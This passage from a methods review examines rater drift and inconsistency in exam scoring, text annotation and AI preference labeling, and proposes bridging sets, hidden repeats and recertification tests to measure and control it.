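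On the fourth set, alpha fell to 0.310. When Pastor and Oostdijk reviewed the labels in order, they found that one annotator sometimes did valid work and then got several tweets in a row wrong, especially near the end of a set. They suspected lapses of attention or overload and left this annotator out of the final phase. Errors in streaks suggest carelessness or fatigue more than a misreading of the rubric. But the streaks may not explain the fall in alpha, because this annotator and one colleague agreed well on the fourth set, with a kappa of 0.746, so much of the disagreement must have involved the remaining annotator.

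Pastor and Oostdijk froze the guidelines for the main phase after all five annotators had labeled and discussed a reference set of 186 tweets, so any later change in the labels can't have been caused by a change in the guidelines. Developers who can't freeze a rubric for months should at least store the rubric version, the rater and the time with every label. Otherwise nobody can check later whether a change in the labels coincided with a change in the rubric.

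Even with these records, a developer can't tell how much of a change the new version caused. Measuring that requires a bridging set, a fixed set of items that raters label under both versions. Suppose the developer of the egg rubric chooses 200 answers that each contain a factual error, and raters judge in month 1 whether each error is minor. In month 4, the developer adds a sentence to the rubric saying that an error is minor if it wouldn't change what the user does. Raters label the set again just before the addition and once more after it.

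| When raters label the bridging set | Rubric version | Slips judged minor |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Month 4, before the addition | 1 | 50% |
| Month 4, after the addition | 2 | 65% |

The share fell by 10 points while the rubric stayed the same and rose by 15 when the developer changed it. Someone who compared only month 1 with the final result would see a rise of 5 points and might conclude that little had happened.

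Raters who see the same answers twice in one month may remember their earlier labels, and they may also change between the two sessions. Uto (2021), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, notes that raters' characteristics often change from one test administration to the next. In month 4, the project can instead randomly assign half the raters to the old version of the rubric and half to the new one. Both groups have had the same amount of practice, so any difference beyond chance comes from the rubric. Raters using the old version must not see the new sentence until they have finished.

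Pastor and Oostdijk could have used the same method to separate the effect of their new rules from that of practice. They would have needed new annotators to label the first set of tweets, with half the annotators using the original guidelines and half using the version from the third set. If alpha had been much higher in the second group, much of the improvement would have been due to the new rules.

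A bridging set can also help a developer decide which old labels to replace. If the new sentence changes labels only on answers with harmless slips, the developer can relabel those answers and keep the other labels.

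## Evidence of drift among exam scorers and classroom observers

Exam programs have looked for rater drift for decades, because a candidate's score shouldn't depend on the day a rater reads the paper. Scoring usually takes place in sessions of a few days or weeks, with long gaps in between. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, used "rater drift" only for a progressive departure from shared criteria within a session, and called differences between sessions "scale instability". AI data collection can resemble one session that lasts for months or a series of separate projects that raters leave and rejoin.

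### Within one session

Congdon and McQueen (2000) found drift within a week. They followed 16 raters who scored writing by 8,285 elementary school pupils, with two raters for each piece. At the end of the week, the raters rescored the first day's scripts. In their review of research on marking, Meadows and Billington (2005) report that ten of the 16 raters differed significantly in severity between the first day and the last. Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013) report in *Marker effects and examination reliability* that nine raters became more severe and one more lenient. They give the total number of raters as ten, perhaps because they counted only those who changed.

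Differences in the quality of the writing can't explain the change, because the raters scored some of the same scripts twice. If raters who change were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time, so something probably affected the whole group. The result also undermines a common correction, in which an exam board estimates each rater's severity once and adjusts all of that rater's scores by the same amount. If a rater becomes harsher during the week, this adjustment overcorrects the early scores and undercorrects the late ones.

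*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* reports the size of such a change in clinical exams. Examiners scored students' performances and, among them, the same set of filmed performances. They scored the films 1.3 points (6.2%) lower when they saw them late in the sequence than when they saw them early, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The exam scores as a whole showed no significant linear trend, so the change could have been missed without the films.

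Larger studies of exam scoring have mostly found that raters, as a group, shift little over time. Pinot de Moira and colleagues (2002) studied 78 raters of an English writing test over several weeks and found them only slightly more severe at the end than at the beginning. Baird and colleagues analyzed three years of geography and psychology exams in England and found no evidence that raters' behavior changed during the marking period.

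In *Rater effects on essay scoring* (2011), Leckie and Baird studied raters of England's national curriculum tests. According to a summary by Baird and colleagues, the raters showed no drift toward severity or leniency as a group, but individual raters' severity varied widely over time. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009), Myford and Wolfe had 101 raters of an Advanced Placement English exam for American high school students score 28 check essays, and looked separately for changes in accuracy and in use of the scale. A small proportion of raters drifted, some toward severity and some toward leniency, and the change usually appeared at a single check rather than as a trend. A project that retrains a rater after one bad check may therefore be responding to a temporary fluctuation.

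Drift can also bring raters closer to the intended standard. *Changes in the severity of marking as a function of number of scripts marked*, a 2009 report from the University of Bristol, compared raters' marks on an English writing test with those of an expert panel over a series of checks. On the shorter of two writing tasks, new raters initially gave marks that were 0.9 too low on average, and experienced raters gave marks that were 0.4 too low. By the fifth check, new raters had become about half a mark more lenient and experienced raters about a quarter of a mark, which cut each group's error by roughly half or more. Most other changes in average severity were not significant.

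These raters knew when they were being checked and that they could lose the work if they did badly. Taplin and Reid's students coded more accurately on the days of announced checks, so these raters may also have been less careful with ordinary scripts. According to the report, the small samples of scripts used in the checks were also unlikely to be representative.

### Toward the group or away from it

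Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters on California's Golden State Examination in five successive periods and found that the raters drifted toward the mean, becoming more alike in severity. During the scoring, the researchers gave feedback on severity to the table leaders, who supervised the raters, and the table leaders interpreted it and passed it on. A planned comparison with a control condition failed. The researchers blamed contamination among the table leaders, presumably meaning that the feedback also influenced the control group's scoring.

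Without a working control group, the movement toward the mean can't be attributed to the feedback. Raters who sit at the same table may converge by talking to one another. Chance can also make raters appear to converge. Suppose half the variance in estimated severities is real and half is estimation error. A rater who appears 0.4 units too severe in the first period would then be expected to appear only 0.2 units too severe in the next, without having changed at all. An analyst can check for this by comparing the spread of the whole group's estimated severities in the first and last periods, which will shrink if the raters are really converging but not if the movement is due to chance alone. Even real convergence can make scores less accurate if most of the group has misread the rubric.

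Rater drift is harder to isolate in classroom observation because teachers may also change during the study. *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2014) used two years of scores for 458 middle school teachers, whose lessons observers had rated with the Classroom Assessment Scoring System–Secondary. It separately estimated trends in the average quality of teaching, the average severity of the observers, and the severity of each observer.

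They found little change in teaching but considerable drift among the observers. The drift was largest in their first days of scoring and continued for almost the whole two years. The observers also grew further apart in severity, whereas those in California had converged. These trends accounted for only a modest part of the variation in scores. Lasting differences between observers and their errors on particular lessons mattered more, so removing the drift would have left most of the inconsistency in place.

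### How new raters develop

Observers may drift most at the start because they are still learning, and learners don't always improve steadily. *How do raters learn to rate?* (2023) followed 30 new raters of an English placement test at a large American university. Between 2016 and 2018, three groups of these raters each went through four rounds of a semester-long certification program. The researchers used a Rasch model to measure agreement, consistency and severity in each round. All three groups showed the same three-stage pattern, which the researchers liken to a U-shaped learning curve.

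On a U-shaped curve, performance gets worse before it recovers. Children learning English often say "went", then "goed" after they notice the past-tense rule, and later "went" again. Raters could plausibly follow a similar pattern. A rater who begins by copying the training examples may do well, then do worse when trying to apply the criteria to unfamiliar cases, and recover after learning what each criterion covers.

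If raters of AI outputs follow the same curve, a project that checks new raters only once could misjudge them. A check during the dip would make a promising rater look unsuitable, and a check before it would suggest the rater had finished learning. However, each group had only about ten members, and a certification program gives new raters more training than many annotation projects do.

Experience also seems to affect how much raters change over time. In a study by Myford (1991), described by Meadows and Billington, three groups of judges scored secondary school students' dramatic performances over one month. Theater enthusiasts' severity changed nearly twice as much as experts', and novices' severity changed nearly twice as much as enthusiasts'.

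### Over several years

One of the longest records comes from the speaking test of Finland's National Certificates of Language Proficiency. In *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024) analyzed data from 2009 to 2019, covering 45 rating sessions, 104 raters and 59,899 examinees. Raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience, though some types of experience had a larger effect than others. Raters who skipped sessions were more likely to be inconsistent.

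Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou describe skipping a session as disconnecting from the community of raters. Raters who skip sessions could plausibly become less consistent because they miss the discussions that keep a group's standards together. But raters were not randomly assigned to skip sessions, and those who did may have been busier or less committed, and might have rated inconsistently even if they had attended. Lamprianou reports a similar pattern among 18 raters of an English writing exam, where those who had disengaged from the community gave less reliable ratings regardless of their experience. Inexperience alone therefore does not explain the pattern, but a lack of commitment still could.

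*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers the writing paper of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. A rater's severity and consistency in one year poorly predicted their severity and consistency in the next. The group as a whole became more stable when the same people returned and less stable when newcomers replaced many of them. An AI developer who replaces half its raters between two rounds of collection should therefore expect the labels to shift, even if every newcomer passes the entrance test.

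Other evidence on long-term stability is mixed. Meadows and Billington cite Lunz and O'Neil (1997), who found that judges mostly kept the same level of leniency for ten years. They also cite Webb, Raymond and Houston (1990), who found a moderate correlation between raters' severity in different years on an oral exam in a health profession, with about 20% of raters changing a great deal. Baird and colleagues found moderate correlations between years for geography raters but no significant correlation for psychology raters.

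A low correlation between raters' estimated severities in different years is weak evidence of drift if the raters differ little in severity. If only a quarter of the variance in the estimates reflects real differences between raters and the rest is error, raters who never changed would show a correlation of only about 0.25 from one year to the next. Baird and colleagues make the same point about their own data, in which differences between raters were small.

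Scoring the same work again avoids this problem. White (1984), also described by Meadows and Billington, reported that California State University hid two essays in a huge batch and had the same readers score them a year apart on a six-point scale. The two scores were identical in 20% of cases and within one point in 58%, compared with 17% and 44% if the readers had chosen scores at random. Two essays are too few to show how reliable the readers were in general, and these two may have been unusually hard to score. The figures also don't show whether the readers had drifted in one direction or were inconsistent.

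### Why individual drift can disappear from the average

The most reassuring result comes from a Measurement Inc. study of a large state testing program in the United States. Using data from three yearly administrations between 2016 and 2018, its researchers compared raters' scores with expert scores on benchmark responses and calculated how changes in severity would have affected students' results. Mathematics scoring was relatively stable, while raters of short English answers became slightly more severe. The cumulative effect of drift on students' scores was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide, or less than 0.25% of the range.

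Measurement Inc. scores exams commercially, so it has an interest in showing that its scoring is stable. The full study appeared in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*, so it has had some outside scrutiny, but an independent analysis of another company's data would be more convincing.

The finding doesn't contradict the studies in which individual raters drifted. Suppose each rater's drift is the sum of a shared part, which moves everyone together, and an individual part, which is as likely to go up as down. If the shared part has a standard deviation of σ_s, the individual part has a standard deviation of σ_i, and n raters do equal amounts of work, the drift in their average score has a standard deviation of

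√(σ_s² + σ_i² / n)

The table shows the result on a seven-point scale when σ_i is 0.4 points.

| Number of raters | No shared drift | Shared drift with a standard deviation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With 400 raters and no shared drift, the average hardly changes, even though about a third of the raters have drifted by more than 0.4 points. Adding raters does not reduce shared (consensual) drift, which can therefore do more damage than larger changes in individual raters.

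Supervision may be one source of shared drift. Baird and colleagues note that Hoskens and Wilson found one team of raters significantly more severe than the others. They also cite an analysis by Baird, Leckie and Meadows in which raters' severity depended on their training group, even though the correct scores came from a central source. In their own study, where nearly all training took place online and raters did not meet their supervisors, they found little or no effect of teams. Online training could have prevented teams from developing their own standards, but the exams also differed, and the geography analysis included only 15 teams.

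A small average effect also doesn't rule out a large effect on an individual candidate. If only one rater scores an essay, that rater's drift affects the score in full. State test scores are less vulnerable because they combine many items, and drift on one item can offset drift on another.

### Changed severity or changed understanding

Most of this evidence concerns severity, which can change even if raters understand the criteria as they did before. Congdon and McQueen's raters became harsher, but tiredness and a changed reading of a criterion could produce the same severity estimate. The results for the clinical examiners, the raters in California and the slightly more lenient raters in Finland are ambiguous in the same way. The Finnish raters who skipped sessions may have been inconsistent because their memory of the criteria had faded, which would be a change in understanding, or because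 they worked less carefully.

Measurement Inc.'s results on essays suggest more strongly that raters changed how they read particular criteria, because the direction of drift depended on the trait. Tiredness or a harsher mood should shift scores on all the traits in the same direction. But the essays and some of the raters probably also changed from year to year, and either could have contributed to the drift. The fluctuations Myford and Wolfe found are evidence against a change in how raters read the criteria, because a rater who has adopted a new reading should keep making the same error at later checks.

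*How do raters learn to rate?* offers the most direct evidence that raters' understanding changes, because it also analyzes the comments they wrote about the essays. But these raters were still in training, so the study shows how understanding develops, not whether experienced raters lose it.

### From exam scripts to AI outputs

The findings on severity apply most directly when raters score AI answers one at a time, because a uniform rise in severity cancels out in pairwise comparisons. The findings on inconsistency apply to both formats.

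Exam scoring is also steadier than rating AI outputs, which probably makes drift less likely. Raters in an exam session score answers to the same questions throughout, usually under a fixed rubric. Raters of AI outputs may see new kinds of answers every week as the model improves, and Levari's experiments suggest that people's standards can shift when clear examples become rare. The lack of common drift in several exam studies is therefore only weak evidence that a group of people rating AI outputs will keep the same standard for six months.

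AI developers keep every prompt and answer on file, so unlike people who observe classrooms live, they can use trend scoring to separate a change in the raters from a change in the model.

Developers also can't assume that drift will average out, because raters often specialize. Suppose a developer is comparing a model that writes long answers with one that writes short answers, and one rater labels all the cooking questions while another labels all the legal ones. At first, each rater prefers the long answers half the time. The cooking rater then drifts to preferring them 60% of the time, and the legal rater drifts to 40%. With equal numbers of questions, the overall win rate stays at 50%, but the developer would conclude that the model with long answers had become better at cooking and worse at law, when only the raters had changed. Assigning questions to raters at random within each subject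 would prevent this, provided that each subject has several qualified raters.

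## Evidence of drift in text annotation and preference data

Labeling text is much more like rating AI outputs than scoring exams is, but researchers have mostly followed annotators for weeks, while exam boards have records covering years. The annotation studies give strong evidence that people contradict their own earlier labels, but it is less clear whether their standards also move in a particular direction. The main studies had no correct labels to compare later work with, so they offer little evidence on whether annotators lost their understanding of a rubric.

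### Changed labels without a direction

In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023), Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran asked native German speakers fluent in English to label 96 texts as hateful or not, and to label them again two to eight weeks later. The 22 people who finished both rounds and passed every attention check repeated 74.5% of their labels on average, with a kappa of 0.49. Half the texts came back in the other language, but people were no less consistent on those, repeating 76.9% of their labels compared with 72.3% on the rest.

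These figures show instability, but they don't show drift. Suppose a rater has a fixed opinion of every text but records the opposite label 15% of the time, at random, on each occasion. The two labels match when both are faithful to the opinion or both are slips, which happens on

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

of the texts. This rater would repeat 74.5% of their labels after two weeks or after two years, and their standard would never have moved.

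If drift keeps changing a rater's standard, the rater should repeat fewer labels after eight weeks than after two. Abercrombie and colleagues saw no further decline as the gap grew, though they had few data points. Drift should also move labels mostly in one direction, which a repetition rate doesn't measure. The majority label was the same in both rounds for 88.4% of texts. One would expect this if many individual changes canceled out, but a small shared shift could also leave most majority labels unchanged.

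Individual people repeated between 20% and 91.6% of their labels. Someone guessing between two options would repeat about half, so the person at 20% probably reversed something systematically, perhaps by confusing the two answer options, whose order the researchers had shuffled.

Abercrombie and colleagues gave annotators only a one-sentence definition of hateful language and two examples, because they wanted the annotators' personal views. A changed label may therefore reflect a changed opinion, which isn't an error in descriptive annotation. The only comparable figure they knew of was a kappa of 0.89, from experts who labeled abusive language under closer supervision. The supervision may have improved agreement, but the experts also labeled different texts for a different task.

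### Three weeks of practice

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Poland that tested more directly how annotation work affects annotators. Ten experts (psychologists and communication specialists) and fifteen teachers, parents or adolescents labeled AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. They marked which of 20 influence techniques each dialogue contained and described the influencer's intentions, the target's reaction and the possible consequences. Each annotator labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch.

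Agreement between annotators on the techniques hardly changed, with Krippendorff's alpha going from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference that was not statistically significant. The total number of technique labels also hardly changed, going from 1,821 to 1,816. But annotators kept, on average, only 65% of their earlier labels for each technique, and most of this change was not visible in the agreement scores or totals.

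Annotators used the category "Liking" 25% less often the second time and "Labeling" 46% more often, and in 15 cases they replaced one with the other. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that annotators were moving from broad, intuitive categories to more specific ones. This could equally be learning or drift toward a reading that the people who defined the categories didn't intend. These were the largest fall and rise among 20 categories, so chance has probably exaggerated them.

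Experts changed more than other annotators in their free-text answers but less in their technique labels. The number of consequences they listed per dialogue rose from 2.28 to 3.27, while other annotators went from 2.45 to 2.51. Experts' agreement with their own earlier technique labels was 0.514, compared with 0.394 for the rest. They seem to have noticed more in the second round without changing their minds more often about which techniques were present.

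The average time annotators spent per dialogue also fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes, and their certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale. Neither change shows that they understood the categories better, because a rater who consistently misreads them will also work quickly and feel sure. Showing better understanding requires error rates, which Bassi and colleagues recorded weekly in a study covered under refresher training.

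Markiewicz and colleagues then compared AI models trained on the early labels with models trained on the late ones. The models had to name the techniques in the main-phase dialogues. A model's score was the number of techniques in both its answer and the annotators' labels, divided by the number in either.

| Model | Early labels | Late labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 3 examples in the prompt | 0.452 | 0.453 |
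| DeepSeek-V3.2, 10 examples | 0.487 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 30 examples | 0.521 | 0.536 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the whole set | 0.268 | 0.275 |

Models trained on the late labels scored higher every time, if only slightly. But the labels used for scoring came from the same annotators during the main phase. After the first 30 dialogues, the researchers had held a session to answer questions and clear up misunderstandings. The early labels came before this session, and both the late labels and the scoring labels came after it. If the session or the practice had led annotators to a shared misreading, models trained on the late labels would still have scored higher. The advantage also appeared only when a technique had to be marked by three of the five annotators to count, and was negligible when two were enough.

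### A ten-week decline in agreement

Agreement fell sharply in a longer project at the University of Pretoria. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes how three native Setswana-speaking students labeled seven batches of about 500 Setswana tweets between March and May, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, and the largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth.

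The students also sped up. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to less than 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But speed doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and they worked about as fast on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about.

Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that two of the students had begun to label on autopilot, because they increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Streaks of errors had led Pastor and Oostdijk to suspect lapses of attention in the enthymeme corpus, but a streak of identical labels is weaker evidence because the labels may all be right. If tweets arrive in random order and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of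 the three labels, the average run should be about

1 / (1 − p₁² − p₂² − p₃²)

In the finished dataset, 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so a fully attentive annotator would give the same label to an average of 1.6 tweets in a row. In a batch with 10% positive, 28% negative and 62% neutral tweets, the average run would be 1.9. Longer runs could therefore come from a change in the mix of tweets. To check, an analyst can shuffle each student's labels within a batch many times and see whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

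The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three students labeled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who work at the same time share a context and similar energy levels. They also note that the later batches coincided with deadlines and tests, when the students spread their work over more days.

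Another possible explanation is that the students discussed their labels in the early weeks. They labeled 901 tweets within a minute of one another. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, this means they stayed within about three to seven tweets of each other, which would be easiest if they were sitting together. The annotation tool hid their labels from each other, but it couldn't stop them from talking. If they did compare labels, 0.92 overstates how well they agreed independently, and part of the later decline only reflects that they stopped working side by side.

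It is also unclear whether the students' understanding of the guidelines changed. Most disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", which the guidelines separated with an explicit rule that a factual statement about a bad event is neutral and an evaluation of it is negative. If the students' understanding of this rule had weakened, disagreement should have grown mainly between these two labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues report in one place that confusion between them increased in the later batches, but in another that it was stable while confusion rose across all pairs. The students don't seem to have labeled any tweets twice, so nobody can tell which students' labeling changed.

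### Hidden repeats and long gaps

Having annotators unknowingly label the same item twice can show whose labels changed, but only over the time between the two labels. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which two of its authors marked 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate. They worked in two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 uses from early in each annotator's queue reappeared later under new identifiers. Across the 80 repeats, one annotator gave the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%.

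The second annotator, the more consistent of the two, marked a larger share of uses as annoying in the second batch than in the first. The hidden repeats couldn't detect a change between batches because each use was repeated within the same batch. The second batch also contained different uses, with more from 2026 papers, and both annotators found uses from those papers annoying far more often than older ones. Trend scoring, with some uses from the first batch repeated in the second, could have shown whether the increase came from a change in the annotator's judgment or from the different uses.

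In a third set, labeled later, the first annotator marked 17.9% of the uses from 2026 papers as annoying, compared with 11.5% in the first two batches together, and reported having become more sensitive to the phrase. The second annotator's rate was 5.0%, compared with 8.3% before, so the earlier jump hadn't lasted. Chance could account for part of both changes. Neither annotator could be wrong, since the instructions defined an annoying use as one that annoyed them. But a rater who has read hundreds of answers with the same verbal habit could similarly lose patience with it and mark the answers down under a rubric that never mentions it.

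The study with the longest gaps between repeats had only one reader. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". She did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. Her segment boundaries were fairly stable (kappa 0.47 to 0.73), but her labels were not (kappa 0.17 to 0.29). In two of the myths, she often used the same function in two readings but started it one step earlier or later.

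Shvets had written the scheme herself, so unfamiliarity with the categories can't explain the changes. But the seven functions had names and no definitions, which left much to her judgment at each reading. She describes the work as a case study, and one person's readings of three myths can't show how raters in general behave. They do suggest that a rater may find the same error in an AI's answer on two occasions but call it minor on only one of them, a possibility worth testing.

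### Inconsistent raters and missing preferences

Drift in preference data is harder to study because the data seldom include repeats. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analyzed two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same person had rated similar material more than once. They chose them because more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, varied wordings or time records needed for this analysis. Results from the ten participants described earlier, who repeated 75 comparisons after three days, give some idea of short-term consistency, but the interval is too short to show how months of work affect it.

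In PluriHarms, 100 people rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how harmful requests to an AI were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

The researchers then split the annotators into two halves by consistency. The more consistent half gave harm ratings averaging 13.2 points higher. When they removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests.

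This shows that the choice of raters can matter a great deal, but not that the new verdicts were better. A strict rater who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent and might give 95 and then 100, while a lenient rater who uses the middle of the scale could easily give 40 and then 60. Strict raters could look more consistent for this reason alone, and removing "inconsistent" raters would then partly mean removing lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. The figure also doesn't transfer directly to choices between two answers, where a uniform difference in severity cancels out.

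In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the same person's scores for identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. They selected the cases for this difference, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often people change their scores. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" 10, then 50, then 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers that people give without having an opinion. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people form on the spot, depending on which considerations come to mind. For example, someone may see a neutral answer about a celebrity as balanced one day and evasive another.

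These classifications depend on the researchers' judgment of what a person could plausibly have an opinion about. At least one of the exchanges also came from a longer conversation, so the correct score for the same words may have varied with context.

Inconsistency of this kind is poor evidence of misunderstanding. A rater who chose A on the egg item one month and B the next might have no fixed interpretation of "minor", might have missed the boiling point once, or might see so little difference between the answers that either would do. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any consistency test, even if the developer meant something else.

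To separate these cases, a project can add a "no real difference" option, which would catch many choices made without a preference. For the rest, it can ask the rater to explain both of their choices without telling them which came first. If the explanations apply the rule differently, the rater probably hasn't settled on a reading of "minor", but if they apply it in the same way, one of the choices was probably a slip. Even when the rubric leaves the choice to the rater, the developer may want to give less weight in training to labels that change.

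### The rater-state hypothesis

Working conditions could also shift raters' judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who work under sustained stress, or with distressing material, may gradually come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. Raters who share a workplace and a schedule could change together, which would be a form of consensual drift.

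They work out how much such a shift could matter. Let p₀ be the share of raters who would normally prefer the more comforting of two answers, f the fraction of labels that raters produce under strain, and δ the change in preference that strain causes. The recorded share is then

p = p₀ + f · δ

If raters normally split evenly between two answers, strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting one, and a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, then the comforting answer is chosen in 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53 of the labels. A reward model that fits this share exactly will score the comforting answer log(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12 higher than the other, instead of scoring them equally. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the difference.

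Training the chat model can enlarge a small bias toward comforting answers. In the idealized case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyze, a reward difference of Δr multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. With a λ of 0.1, a reward difference of 0.12 in favor of the comforting answer would make its odds about 3.3 times as high. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, so the figure is only an illustration.

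The values for f and δ are invented, and nobody has shown that the effect exists. Most of the evidence on psychological strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and much less is public about people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their idea as a hypothesis and propose an audit. The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of an open model and measure, for example, how early in an answer the model offers reassurance. It would test whether these measurements work, but reassuring answers could have many causes other than strained raters.

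Their most direct prediction is that raters' preference for unconditional validation rises with their total exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires records of which rater saw what and when, which developers and their contractors hold. Even with those records, a simple correlation wouldn't show that exposure was the cause, because exposure grows along with practice and often with changes in the models. A confirmed effect also might not reflect a change in how raters understand the rubric. If the rubric doesn't prescribe how much comfort an answer should offer, a strained rater could understand it perfectly and still choose differently.

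### A study that would measure drift

A developer could measure drift in preference data by adding a few hundred old pairs to a project it is already running. Before the work starts, the people who wrote the rubric would label these pairs and note which clause decides each one. Some pairs should resemble the egg item. The pairs would stay the same throughout the study, while new versions of the chat model supply the rest of the queue.

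The developer would recruit all the raters at once and randomly assign half to start in month 1 and half in month 6, with the same training. The early starters would label some of the fixed pairs in their first weeks and again, unannounced, in months 3 and 6. The late starters would label the same pairs in month 6. The left and right positions of the answers should vary, so that a habit of choosing one side doesn't look like a stable preference.

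| Early starters, month 6 compared with month 1 | Late starters, month 6 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels change about equally in both directions | Similar to early starters in month 1 | Instability without drift |
| Labels move in one direction | Similar to early starters in month 1 | The months of work changed the early starters' standard |
| Labels move in one direction | Similar to early starters in month 6 | Something outside the work, such as familiarity with better chatbots, changed everyone's standard |

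Some early starters will leave before month 6, and those who stay may be unusually careful. The developer should therefore compare each remaining rater's current labels with their earlier ones before comparing the two groups. If labels have moved in one direction, the rubric writers' labels and an announced test can help show whether the raters' understanding has changed.

The number of repeats needed depends on how small a shift the developer wants to detect. Suppose raters change a quarter of their labels on pairs like the egg item, about as many as in the hate speech experiment. If 15% of all labels move toward the accurate answer and 10% toward the fuller one, the net shift is 5 percentage points. Detecting that shift with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 780 repeated comparisons. Detecting a 10-point net shift takes about 190. Forty raters who each repeat 20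 pairs would provide 800 comparisons, enough to detect a 5-point shift in the group, but 20 pairs per rater are far too few to measure each rater separately.

These figures assume that every comparison is independent, but comparisons made by raters who share a workplace may not be. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Spreading the study across several contractors would help. To test the rater-state hypothesis as well, the developer could randomly assign some raters fewer distressing prompts and check whether their labels on the fixed pairs stay closer to those from month 1.

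At 10 to 15 minutes per pair, 800 repeats would take raters 130 to 200 hours. That is little time for a project that collects hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and the developer would need to collect the repeats only once to learn whether its raters drift enough to justify regular retesting.

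## Recertification: how often raters need retesting

Recertification is a repeated test that raters must pass to stay on a project. It works much like the entrance test, except that the raters taking it have already produced thousands of labels for the project. Project managers have to decide which gold items to use, what score counts as a pass, when to hold the test and what happens to raters who fail.

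### Parts of a retest

As with retakes of the entrance test, the gold items have to be new and about as hard as the ones they replace. If raters average 90% on one set in month 1 and 84% on another in month 4, either the raters have got worse or the second set is harder. To find out which, a project can prepare both sets before the work starts, give each set to half the raters in month 1 and swap the sets in month 4. If both halves score lower the second time, the raters have got worse.

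The passing standard also has to stay the same. In *Is the NIHSS Certification Process Too Lenient?*, Hills, Josephson and colleagues (2009) examined the certification test for the NIHSS, a scale hospitals use to rate stroke severity. The scoring method allowed several correct answers, and these had changed over time, so people who passed in different years may have met different standards.

A project can retest raters at fixed intervals or after events such as a long absence, a failed hidden check or a new version of the rubric. It can suspend raters who fail until they pass, require refresher training before they retake the test, or remove them from the project.

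A failed recertification also casts doubt on the rater's earlier work. In their guidelines for training raters in neuroscience trials, West, Daniel and colleagues (2014) advise sponsors to decide before a study begins what a failure will mean for the data that rater has already collected. If a rater passes in March and fails in June, the change could have come at any time in between, so three months of labels are suspect. If the rater's mistakes all concern one clause of the rubric, the project can relabel only the items that depend on it. The rater's results on hidden gold items from those months may also narrow down when the change happened.

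Recertification measures how well raters apply the rubric without the help of a calibration session, which is meant to bring their judgments into line with it before they start. The test should come before calibration, because a rater who has forgotten a clause could relearn it during calibration and then pass. Some programs combine the two, as the GRE does by requiring raters to qualify through calibration before they score.

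### How long calibration lasts

The effect of a single calibration can last for days. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, researchers at ETS, which runs the GRE, had 46 experienced raters each score up to 630 essays on one of two types of question. The effect of the first day's calibration lasted through at least three days of scoring, and the researchers concluded that GRE raters may not need to calibrate daily.

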